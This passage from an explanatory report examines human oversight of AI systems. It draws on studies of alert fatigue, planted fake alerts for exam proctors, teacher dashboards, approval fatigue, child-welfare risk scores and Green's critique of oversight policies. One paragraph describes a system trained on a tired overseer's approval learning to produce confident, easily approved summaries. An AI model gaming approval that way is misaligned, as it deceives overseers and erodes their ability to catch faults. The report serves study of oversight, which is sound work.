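| 100 | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 93% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in all three rows. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more faults. If the evidence follows the usual two bell curves, one for normal operation and one for faults, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would leave only ten false alerts in the last row, but the detector would then catch 53 per cent of faults instead of 80. Adding alerts for more figures catches more faults but produces more false alerts, just as a longer table of estates contains more false leads.

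People respond to a stream of poor alerts by acting on fewer of them. Jessica Ancker and colleagues, in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), found that clinicians became less likely to accept electronic reminders as they received more of them, especially repeated ones. It is hard to say how much of this is a mistake. If 93 per cent of alerts are false, a clerk who investigates each one thoroughly wastes most of the effort, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The council would do better to improve the alerts than to remind the clerk to take them seriously.

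In the middle row of the table, 99.8 per cent of the cases without an alert are sound, so an overseer who assumes that such a case is sound will nearly always be right. But they will miss the 20 of the 100 faults that raise no alert, however carefully they examine the alerts.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system for reviewing payments in SNAP, the US programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. In the standard version, AI flags 80 per cent of the detectable errors and reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors it flags, so reviewers who look only at flags correct 64 per cent of the detectable errors. When the simulation made the AI's detection less reliable, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with flags alone, and 25 reached it when unflagged cases also remained open to ordinary review.

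A weakness of the combined scheme is that a flagged case gets no second look, so if the reviewer fails to correct the error, nobody else will. When the reviewers' success rate was reduced from 80 to 60 per cent, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with flags alone and 24 with combined review. These results come from assumptions rather than observations of reviewers, but the structure carries over to the housing office. There, the weekly sample from the bottom of the list is the clerk's ordinary review, and it should include some requests that an alert has already covered.

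### Proctors and faked cheating alerts

Few organisations test what their reviewers do when an alert is wrong. Duolingo tested this for its online English exam, whose results can affect university admissions and visas. An AI model analyses how test takers type and raises an alert if someone seems to be copying text instead of composing it. A trained exam supervisor, called a proctor, then watches the recording and accepts or rejects the alert.

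Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, randomly selected 170 finished sessions in which neither the model nor the proctors had found anything wrong. They attached a fake copying alert to each and mixed the sessions into the proctors' normal work without telling them. The test takers already had their certified scores, so no one could be harmed. Proctors rejected an estimated 50 per cent of the fakes.

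Duolingo then removed "irregular typing patterns" from the guidelines' list of suspicious signs. The alert was itself about typing, so a proctor could have confirmed it by citing the same typing it had flagged. The revised guidelines also added external resources, such as a second screen or notes, to the list and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. Several months later, the researchers repeated the test with 170 other sessions.

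| Alerts that proctors rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine | 9% | 13% |

For overseers, rejecting a fake alert is a hit. If every genuine alert was correct, rejecting one is a false alarm. On that assumption, d′ rose from 1.34 to 1.68 and the criterion fell from 0.67 to 0.29, so proctors became better at telling fake alerts from genuine ones and readier to overrule the AI. These figures are rough because some genuine alerts were surely wrong, and Belzak and colleagues had no way of knowing which. The two tests also used different sessions, and no group of proctors kept the old guidelines for comparison, so something other than the guidelines may have contributed to the change between February and July.

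The averages combined very different results for different groups of test takers. Under the original guidelines, proctors rejected 68 per cent of the fake alerts about Western test takers, 40 per cent of those about Indian ones and 18 per cent of those about Chinese ones. Under the revised guidelines, the rates were 87, 58 and 71 per cent. Each group contained between 15 and 30 people, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. But if an overseer corrects the AI for one group and defers to it for another, the outcomes can be unfair even when the detector is fair.

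In *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, a talk about the experiment, Lee (2026) reported that the proctors consistently scored above 90 per cent on the company's accuracy checks, yet accepted half of the fake alerts. A reviewer who agreed with everything would score well on checks made up mostly of correct alerts. Lee also stressed that the company had changed only the instructions, not the model or the interface.

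This is unusually good evidence because the proctors were doing their actual job and were not warned about the planted faults. Unlike the clerk, though, they reviewed recordings after the exam, so they did not have to act quickly to stop ongoing harm, and they judged single sessions instead of a summary of many.

### Teachers watching a live class

Classrooms offer field evidence with a live summary. Pupils work through maths problems in *intelligent tutoring systems*, software that adapts problems and hints to each pupil, while a teacher without AI training watches a display and decides whom to help. One such display is Lumilo, a pair of mixed-reality glasses that show indicators for each pupil as the teacher looks around the room. Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, list the states it distinguishes:

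- *idle*: no interaction with the software for at least two minutes;
- *struggle*: three or more attempts to master a skill without success, despite the software's support;
- *misuse*: rapid guessing or abuse of hints;
- *doing well*: errors in less than 20 per cent of the last ten actions.

Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven tested the glasses in *Student Learning Benefits of a Mixed-Reality Teacher Awareness Tool in AI-Enhanced Classrooms* (2018). Across 18 middle-school classes, they compared the full glasses with a reduced version that let teachers monitor pupils without the analytics, and with no glasses. Pupils' test scores rose more from before the lessons to after them when their teacher had the full version than in either of the other arrangements, and the gap between pupils with weaker and stronger prior knowledge narrowed. The comparison with the reduced version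 makes the result more convincing, because both groups of teachers wore smart glasses, so novelty can't explain the difference. Unlike most studies of displays, the trial also measured what oversight was meant to improve, in this case pupils' learning.

Jin and colleagues analysed 1.4 million interactions between 339 pupils in 14 classes and the MATHia tutoring system, along with the teachers' own records of whom they had helped. Pupils who had received help before were more likely to receive it again, even after the analysis accounted for their current state. Idle pupils did not get sustained attention, although the nine teachers interviewed for the same project most often ranked idleness and misuse as the signals that would prompt them to go to a pupil.

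Help was correlated with learning in the same session but did not predict how well pupils acquired skills in later sessions. The help was not assigned at random, and a teacher may know about needs that the software does not record, so this doesn't prove that the repeat visits were mistakes. It does suggest adding to a live display a simple list of the pupils, or estates, that the overseer has not looked at for a while.

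These displays mainly show how pupils are doing and give little information about whether the software is working properly. If the tutor gave a class problems that were far too hard, the teacher would see a class of struggling pupils. One teacher in the interviews interpreted a large number of idle signals as a flaw in the lesson and replanned it immediately. This was the right kind of inference, but the display had no indicator to distinguish a bad lesson from a bad update.

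*ClassAid* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to oversight of the AI itself. The researchers gave each of 54 students in a programming class an AI teaching assistant, and gave the instructor a live view of their exchanges. The instructor could switch an assistant between code examples, general hints, an automatic choice of the two, and silence. In the lesson they describe, every assistant began with hints. After ten minutes the instructor switched some slow students' assistants to code examples, and after twenty switched every assistant to the automatic choice. The researchers planted no faults and had no comparison class, so we know that an instructor can use such controls during a lesson, but not whether these switches were the right ones.

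### What each control costs

The four modes in ClassAid let an instructor act on one student's assistant without stopping the rest. Most systems offer less precise controls. The controls for the repair ranking differ in how much harm they do when nothing was wrong and in whether the clerk can undo them.

| Control | Cost of using it needlessly | Can the clerk undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one request | A few minutes, and perhaps one tenant in the wrong place | Yes, until a crew has set off |
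| Pause the weekly learning but keep the ranking | One improvement arrives late | Yes |
| Roll back the last update | The whole list loses whatever the update improved | Yes, if the council has kept the newer version |
| Stop the system | Someone has to rank the queue by hand | The system can restart, but the lost day is gone |
| Escalate to a specialist | An hour of the specialist's time | No, but it changes nothing else |

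A control that is reversible and causes little disruption takes less evidence to justify, so a clerk who has several can respond to a doubtful alert without ignoring it or stopping the system. For an adaptive system, the most useful is probably the pause in learning, which leaves the service running and keeps a fault from affecting the next update while the clerk investigates. The clerk also needs the rollback, because the pause won't repair a ranking that is already bad, but neither control can recall crews who have already left.

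Even correcting a single request changes how the system treats later ones if it learns from corrections. The design of the button then determines what it learns. Lee gives an example from exam supervision, in which an alert reports headphones and the proctor sees a hearing aid. Asked only "flag this session?", the proctor answers no. If the company also uses that answer to train the detector, it counts as a detection error, even though the detector correctly recognised a headphone-like object and the rules allowed it. Asking separately whether the detection was correct and whether it calls for action would prevent this confusion. The clerk could have the same problem with a boiler fault that the system ranks correctly but that has to wait for a part.

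An overseer can also intervene while an agent is working through a plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues) reports from a user study that people can inspect and refine the intermediate steps of a multi-agent plan instead of checking only the final output. The paper describes the decision to do so as a trade-off between effort, control and risk. Steering makes sense early in a plan, when one wrong assumption would spoil the rest, and whenever the next step is irreversible.

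### From a figure to the cases behind it

To choose between these controls, the clerk usually has to examine the data behind the figure. *Drill-down* means opening a summary to see its parts. For example, the clerk might go from the overall error rate to one estate, then to a list of jobs, and finally to a tenant's message.

Easy access to evidence does not ensure that people use it. Duolingo's proctors had the recording and an alert marking particular moments in it, but under the original guidelines they still accepted half of the fakes. They did better once they had instructions on what to look for.

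Drilling down also gives a biased sample. Suppose the error rate rises from 4 to 6 per cent after an update, and the clerk opens ten of the 60 errors in the next 1,000 jobs. About 40 of the 60 would have occurred anyway, so on average only three or four of the ten are part of the increase. Because the clerk sees only errors, they could easily blame the update for all ten. A better screen would show ten errors from before the update next to ten from after it, along with a few jobs the system got right.

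### Asking for the overseer's judgement first

Designers can also use *cognitive forcing*, which means interface features that require some deliberate thought at the moment of decision. For example, people may have to record their own answer first or wait before the AI's recommendation appears. These features are meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

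The best-known evidence for forcing designs comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several of them with ordinary AI explanations. They reduced people's reliance on wrong recommendations, but participants gave the most effective ones the least favourable ratings. An organisation that picks interfaces by satisfaction survey would tend to reject those designs.

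The heart-sound study, however, found no benefit from asking doctors to classify each recording before seeing the system's answer. The two results are compatible, because recording an answer in advance helps only if the person has reason to stand by it when the system disagrees, and the doctors never learned which answers were right. Answering first may work better for the clerk, who hears from the crews within days. The clerk can't rank nine hundred requests independently, but could rank ten a day before seeing the system's order. The display could then show how often the two rankings differed and which turned out to be right.

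In a related approach, Duolingo's revised guidelines required proctors to have independent evidence to uphold an alert but not to reject one, so proctors rejected more alerts, including some genuine ones. The same rule could do harm in the housing office. If the clerk must document evidence before every rollback but not when leaving the system alone, needless rollbacks will fall, but missed faults will probably rise. An organisation should require evidence for whichever decision does more damage when it is wrong.

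### Approval fatigue

Many software agents also interrupt the overseer by pausing before a risky step to ask for approval. People who get a steady stream of these requests stop reading them closely, which is known as *approval fatigue*.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, for this reason, referring more decisions to a person can be less safe than referring fewer. Suppose the clerk's agent proposes 200 actions a day, four of them harmful. One policy asks the clerk to approve only the 20 riskiest, which include three of the harmful ones. With so few requests, the clerk stops 90 per cent of the harmful actions they review, or about 68 per cent of all harmful actions. Another policy asks about all 200, and the tired clerk stops only 40 per cent. The second policy is better only if the clerk can still catch more than 68 per cent while answering ten times as many requests.

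Asking less often causes another problem if the agent then presents everything at the end. Lee describes programmers who approve one enormous set of changes and inspect it later, and others who must approve every file and click yes repeatedly. Lee suggests dividing the work into steps that a person can review and showing the agent's assumptions early. The size of a step should also depend on what can be undone. The clerk could review 30 reorderings of the list as one batch, because a bad one is easy to reverse, but should separately approve an email to all tenants before it goes out.

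### Does overseeing wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, takes the worry about fatigue much further and claims that "oversight degrades the overseer". It argues, roughly, that reliable oversight requires attention, awareness of the situation, critical judgement and skill in the underlying task, and that people keep these abilities by using them. Because agents take over the work that exercised these abilities and leave a stream of approvals too fast and too long to examine, the paper concludes that overseers get worse at the job by doing it.

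In an adaptive system, a feedback loop would make the effects of overseer fatigue worse. If developers treat a person's approval as a sign of success and train the system on it, a tired overseer who approves whatever reads smoothly will teach the system to produce confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve. This can happen without anyone intending it if approval doesn't reliably reflect the quality of the work.

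*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) presents no measurements of its own, and most of the effects it cites come from related activities. The early research on brain activity, for example, concerns people writing essays with a language model, and much of the paper's evidence about overseers of coding agents is self-reported. The paper also cites more closely related clinical evidence from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who found that after clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, detection declined in the procedures doctors performed without it. The decline affected a skill that matters for checking, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in the same period, and these doctors were using an assistant rather than supervising an agent. To support the paper's central claim, researchers would have to follow two groups over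 months, one overseeing an agent and one doing the task by hand, and test both on planted faults.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. This distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting would be harder. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that tools are necessary but can't fix long shifts or a mismatch between the person and the job. The studies of summaries and alerts support at least the claim that tools are insufficient. The third objection is that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training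 on human preferences inherits the faults of tired human raters.

The paper's practical proposals don't depend on the strong claim. They include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and not assigning oversight to anyone who gains when the output is approved. The paper also proposes measuring attention, for instance by checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before. It warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure.

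One proposal is to plant known errors, or *canaries*, in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them, as Duolingo did with its alerts. One planted fault a week would give the clerk about 50 a year. If the clerk caught 40, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hit rate would run from about 66 to 90 per cent, which is precise enough to notice a serious decline from one year to the next. Canaries also make faults less rare, which might counter the low-prevalence effect.

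Planted faults may not keep people alert for long. In "Looks Fine to Me", participants detected 39 per cent of silent defects before they had met a visible failure in the same round and 40 per cent afterwards. The only hint of a benefit was in the task immediately after the failure. The council would also have to plant its faults in a copy of the display or in closed jobs, as Duolingo did with finished exams, because a planted fault in the live list could send a crew past a real gas leak.

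## What overseers without specialist training can and cannot do

The council can plant faults to measure how often the clerk misses them, but this won't show what knowledge the clerk lacked. An overseer may lack knowledge of the task, knowledge of AI or practice with the particular system, and each gap tends to produce different mistakes. The gaps also need different remedies. For example, a course on machine learning won't teach the clerk to recognise which kinds of damp are dangerous.

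### Missing knowledge of the task

People who don't know a task can't check an output against their own judgement, so they tend to accept wrong outputs. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), participants reviewed a system that classified arthropods, such as insects and spiders, and then estimated its accuracy. Although everyone saw the same level of accuracy, novices overestimated it and trusted the system more than people who knew the subject did. People who knew the subject could over- or underestimate the accuracy, depending on when the system's correct answers appeared.

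Experts more often make the opposite mistake, discounting advice that is better than their own judgement. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research that found this. In one example, professional forecasters used an algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Some of this may reflect confidence rather than knowledge. The paper itself classifies people by how expert they consider themselves.

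Few studies compare novices and experts on the same checking task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective. Everyone first completed a short module on effective praise. In most rounds, participants saw the output of an AI system that was right in 80 per cent of cases.

| | Trained tutors | Online workers |
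|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Correct with AI | 72% | 76% |
| Rejected the AI's wrong verdicts | 30% | 20% |
| Rejected the AI's right verdicts | 18% | 11% |

The figures with AI are averages over four versions of the interface, and the last row is derived from the other figures. The paper's overall rates for following wrong verdicts, 66 per cent for tutors and 74 per cent for online workers, are lower than the table implies because they include the rounds without AI.

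In signal detection terms, rejecting a wrong verdict is a hit and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. These averages give a d′, or sensitivity, of about 0.4 for both groups, and a criterion, or reluctance to reject, of 0.71 for the tutors and 1.03 for the online workers. The tutors were more willing to overrule the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. Someone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 80 per cent, higher than either group.

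This is weak evidence about real expertise, because the tutors were no better than the online workers even without AI. They were also much younger, averaging 22 compared with 39. In "Looks Fine to Me", where experience probably did bring skill, advanced programmers resolved far more silent defects than beginners.

Even experts may overlook what a system has left out. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) studied 18 clinicians who labelled passages in medical text. When the software had already filled in all its labels, they still changed wrong ones but were less likely to mark passages the software had missed. They believed they had been thorough. Clinicians who were better at the task were no less prone to misplaced trust. The clerk may likewise move up a damp report that is too low on the list but never wonder why a whole street has sent none.

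### Missing knowledge of AI, and missing practice

A clerk who knows housing but not AI will probably go wrong later, when deciding what a figure means and what to do about it. For example, the clerk may welcome a falling error rate when it is falling only because the system has stopped sending crews to difficult jobs, or roll back an update when a hard frost caused the problem.

These examples are inferences. No experiment seems to have given AI specialists and non-specialists the same display and compared their interventions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in investigative work, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible practice there. Its open questions include the minimum familiarity with language models that an overseer needs.

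An overseer without practice doesn't know what normal looks like. A new clerk may treat harmless jumps as faults, and after a few false alarms may dismiss a real fault as harmless. Direct comparisons of overseers with and without practice are scarce too. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference in "Looks Fine to Me", but those participants reviewed single pieces of code and didn't watch one system over time. Unlike the other kinds of knowledge, practice comes just from doing the job, and an update to the system can immediately make it obsolete.

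### Call screeners and a faulty risk score

Overseers who know the task can catch some of a system's errors without AI training, as a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that displays a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool marks the call as a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

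For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores calculated from incorrect histories. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have displayed, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers sent for investigation 66 per cent of all calls marked mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those marked mandatory by mistake, so they overrode wrong marks more often than right ones. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation when the score was too low, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Scores that were too high made little difference to their decisions except in the top band. Workers may have preferred making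 a needless visit to missing a case of abuse.

The corrected score is also a prediction, so a departure from it isn't necessarily a mistake. But the later visits suggest that the workers had noticed something real. After visiting families in the 11 to 15 band, investigators accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. Workers still followed most of the wrong mandatory marks, however, and the supervisors who approved the overrides may deserve some of the credit for them.

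The workers had much more information than the score. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, but we can't tell from the data.

An overseer who has only a display may lack all of this. Suppose a similar fault deletes tenants' earlier complaints from the housing system's inputs. The ranking moves their damp reports down, and a screen that uses the same query also shows no earlier complaints. The ranking and the screen then agree because both rely on the same incomplete data. The clerk needs a source that the fault hasn't affected, such as the message in which a tenant writes that this is her third report since October.

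Correcting cases also didn't lead the workers to the fault itself. The paper suggests that they might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the original records.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the wider research. His argument has four steps:

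1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. People can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require.
3. The condition therefore makes flawed algorithms look safe and shifts the blame for harm to frontline staff.
4. Governments should have to show that a particular form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

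The argument depends mostly on its second step. Green cites research in which people followed inaccurate advice and discounted accurate advice. London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations, and training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Green also notes the irony, described by Bainbridge, that the people who have to check the algorithm are the ones it was meant to outperform.

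For the third step, Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he himself said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use such a system were mainly responsible.

His remedy is *institutional oversight*, which would first require an agency to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it. Developers would test people working with the algorithm in the laboratory, first with lay people, because such studies are quick and cheap, and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm, such as by checking overrides for racial disparities. Everyone should assume the oversight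 doesn't work until there is evidence that it does.

The call-screening study is the most direct evidence against the second step. Green acknowledges it in half a sentence, then cites a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. Both results can be true, because the call screeners had independent evidence that many overseers lack.

Much of his evidence also concerns whether overrides improve decisions on average. That is too strict a test when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. In the earlier example, a clerk with the best possible threshold made three needless interventions for every justified one. The judges can't be defended this way, because their overrides added racial disparities.

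Explanations can help overseers more than Green suggests. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when explanations made the mistakes more obvious. However, only 15 people saw the explanations that made mistakes most obvious, and that study was exploratory. It is also unclear how a designer would produce such explanations for unknown faults, because software that could reliably point out its own mistakes could usually correct them.

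Sterz and colleagues call for a balanced approach. They argue that oversight can work if it meets the four conditions of effectiveness, so a failed experiment may show only that one condition was missing. Duolingo's proctors rejected many more fake alerts after the company rewrote its guidelines, which is hard to explain if people are inherently incapable of oversight. But Duolingo discovered the problem only because it ran the kind of test Green wants.

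Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch an AI agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone. They conclude that people should supervise agents more closely while the agents are running, partly because no test before deployment could cover everything a flexible agent might do.

Green's "cannot" is therefore too strong, but he is right that nobody should take effective oversight for granted. His point about legitimacy doesn't depend on the experiments. He argues that even a perfect overseer couldn't make an unjust use of an algorithm acceptable, and might make that use harder to oppose.

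His argument applies to people who judge single predictions as the algorithm makes them, so it doesn't directly cover a clerk who rolls back an update. His call for testing carries over, but a single test isn't enough for an adaptive system, because a test in March measures only how well people oversaw the March version.

### When crowd workers chose to step in

In most of this research, people accept or reject a finished output. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) instead let untrained people decide when to interrupt. Fifty online workers played teacher to a student solving brain teasers. The student's reasoning was a fixed text that the researchers had generated in advance with a small language model, so participants were not watching an adaptive AI system in use. They could also see the correct solution, which few overseers can.

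Half of the participants revealed the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could message the student at any point. The other half read all of the reasoning before saying whether and where they would have stepped in. Four larger language models did the same task. When the models saw the whole text, the researchers also gave them a verdict on whether the student's answer was right.

| | Share of cases with an intervention | Average point in the text | When the student would have failed | When the student would have succeeded |
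|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, step by step | 74% | 74% | 83% | 37% |
| Models, step by step | 94% | 24% | almost 100% | 72% |
| People, whole text first | 79% | 63% | 89% | 40% |
| Models, whole text first | 71% | 57% | 89% | 0% |

Step by step, people intervened later than the models and much less often when the student needed no help. The models often stepped in before the student had made a mistake. People missed about one failure in six; the rates for students who would have failed are calculated from the paper's totals. Waiting gave people more evidence, and a student may learn from struggling for a while, but a tenant with a gas leak does not benefit from the delay.

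Some of the apparent false alarms were reasonable. People who had read the whole text sent 12 messages when the student would have succeeded anyway. Four of these were praise or confirmation, and others pointed out a faulty step on the way to the right answer. Scoring only by the final answer does not distinguish useful remarks from needless interruptions.

Across puzzles, mathematics and programming problems, the models' step-by-step interventions turned 25.5 per cent of the student's answers from wrong to right and 5.4 per cent from right to wrong. Teo and colleagues report no such figures for people's messages, so it is unclear whether people's greater restraint helped the student more.

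There was no detectable difference between participants with and without teaching experience in how often or when they intervened. The researchers deliberately chose puzzles that require little special knowledge, so this result is not evidence about fields where knowledge of the task matters.

### Training, practice and feedback

The most obvious lesson for a new overseer is a list of what the system usually gets wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which failures to teach:

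coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct results in the group

In the earlier example, the housing system made 40 mistakes, 30 of them in 100 damp reports, so damp had a coverage of 75 per cent and an error ratio of 30/70, or 0.43. The paper used a threshold of 0.5, or one error in three cases, but recommends a lower one when errors are dangerous. "Check the damp reports" would have been a good lesson before the update. Afterwards, damp accounted for only 5 of 30 errors and its error ratio was 0.05, so the lesson was out of date.

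The paper found a similar difficulty with real models. On the same set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five kinds of problem above the threshold, covering 37.6 per cent of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2 per cent. Replacing the model can therefore make a training course out of date and may also leave less to teach. Automated methods for finding such patterns had mixed success.

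Results from teaching people a system's weak spots are also mixed. In earlier work by Mozannar and colleagues, this teaching improved people's accuracy when an image-recognition model assisted them, but not when a language model helped them answer exam questions. Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may correctly decide not to trust the model and still be unable to answer the question alone. When they instead tested whether people could predict the model's failures, teaching did help.

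Recognizing a likely error is useful even when an overseer can't correct it. For example, a clerk who can tell that a ranking is probably wrong can hold it back without knowing what it should be.

Feedback on results is another way to learn, but the evidence for it is limited. Participants in "Looks Fine to Me" caught more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions performed, though feedback may not have been the reason. In the speed-dating experiment by Ahn and colleagues, feedback helped only modestly.

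Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose regular exercises that test whether staff recognise mistakes in AI advice. The exercises could also teach staff if they learned afterwards what they had missed. The paper argues for drills but does not show that they improve performance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged an AI they knew to be right most of the time, and warns that giving them meaningful help is difficult.

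Little is known about how long these improvements last. The coding participants improved within a single session. Duolingo ran its second test several months after its first, but the proctors had the new guidelines to follow, so the result is evidence that good standing instructions help, not that proctors remember what they learned. An organisation with an adaptive system would do better to keep a short, dated list of current weak spots on the screen than to rely on an annual course.

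### What overseers say they need

The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* collected opinions and did not measure performance. The 12 participants, in four groups, were psychologists and computer scientists who had graded tests before, but never with AI. They had 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Participants wanted to have their role clearly explained, to understand the AI's abilities and reasoning, to contribute meaningfully to the work, and to have contact with colleagues. Most began by regrading every test, so two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for single tests to discourage overseers from doing this. Participants also asked for confidence scores so that overseers could start with the cases where the AI's confidence was lowest. The scores would help only if they were also low for the cases the AI got wrong.

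Some of the participants' preferences could make oversight worse. Several wanted the AI to behave like a colleague, but the paper notes that a humanlike appearance may increase bias. One participant felt bad about taking points away from students, and another thought that giving too many points did no harm. Graders who feel this way will probably correct marks that are too low and leave marks that are too high, even if the AI makes both mistakes equally often.

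One group separated detecting errors from fixing them. A non-expert overseer may need that separation more than any extra information on the screen.

### When to pause and call someone else

The clerk can see that a ranking is wrong without knowing why. If the mistake is obvious and affects one tenant, the clerk should correct it. If several estates suddenly look odd and the cause could be the update, the weather or the crews, the clerk may not know enough to diagnose the problem. It is then better to pause the weekly learning, move any urgent requests by hand and call a specialist. Pausing isn't always safe, though, and stopping the whole ranking on a freezing night could do more harm than using a slightly bad list.

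Suppose the clerk from the earlier example, who intervenes on 40 faulty and 95 sound days in 1,000, refers all 135 cases to a specialist instead of rolling back the update. If the specialist judges 90 per cent of both kinds correctly, the council makes 36 justified rollbacks and about ten needless ones. The share of rollbacks that are justified rises from 30 per cent to about 79 per cent, but the council misses 14 faults instead of ten.

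Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the total harm falls only from 285 units to about 276, before counting the specialist's time. But a phone call takes less evidence to justify than a rollback, so the clerk can call more often. Making 180 referrals instead of 135 reduces the harm to about 230 units, so a clerk who waits to be sure before calling loses most of the benefit.

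The specialist needn't know much about housing. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that organisations can train people to detect AI failures without making them experts in the task, and that a team can share the oversight. The clerk can explain that reports of black mould near a cot are urgent, and the specialist can find out why the new version ignores the word "cot".

For this to work, the council has to let the clerk pause the learning without asking permission. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to override its highest-risk marks. That may make sense when the risky choice is not to investigate, but requiring approval for a harmless pause would only delay it. The council also has to name a specialist who will answer before the next weekly update, and decide what happens if nobody does. Otherwise, as Green fears, the clerk may still be blamed for a problem they have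 passed on.

The specialist's workload can be hard to predict from a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 jobs. A council that plans its staffing from the supplier's accuracy figure could easily have too few people to answer the phone.

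Finally, the specialist should tell the clerk what each referral turned out to be. Over a year of weekly updates, this could teach the clerk which odd-looking weeks are harmless. If a manager complains about every needless call, the clerk will learn to stop calling.
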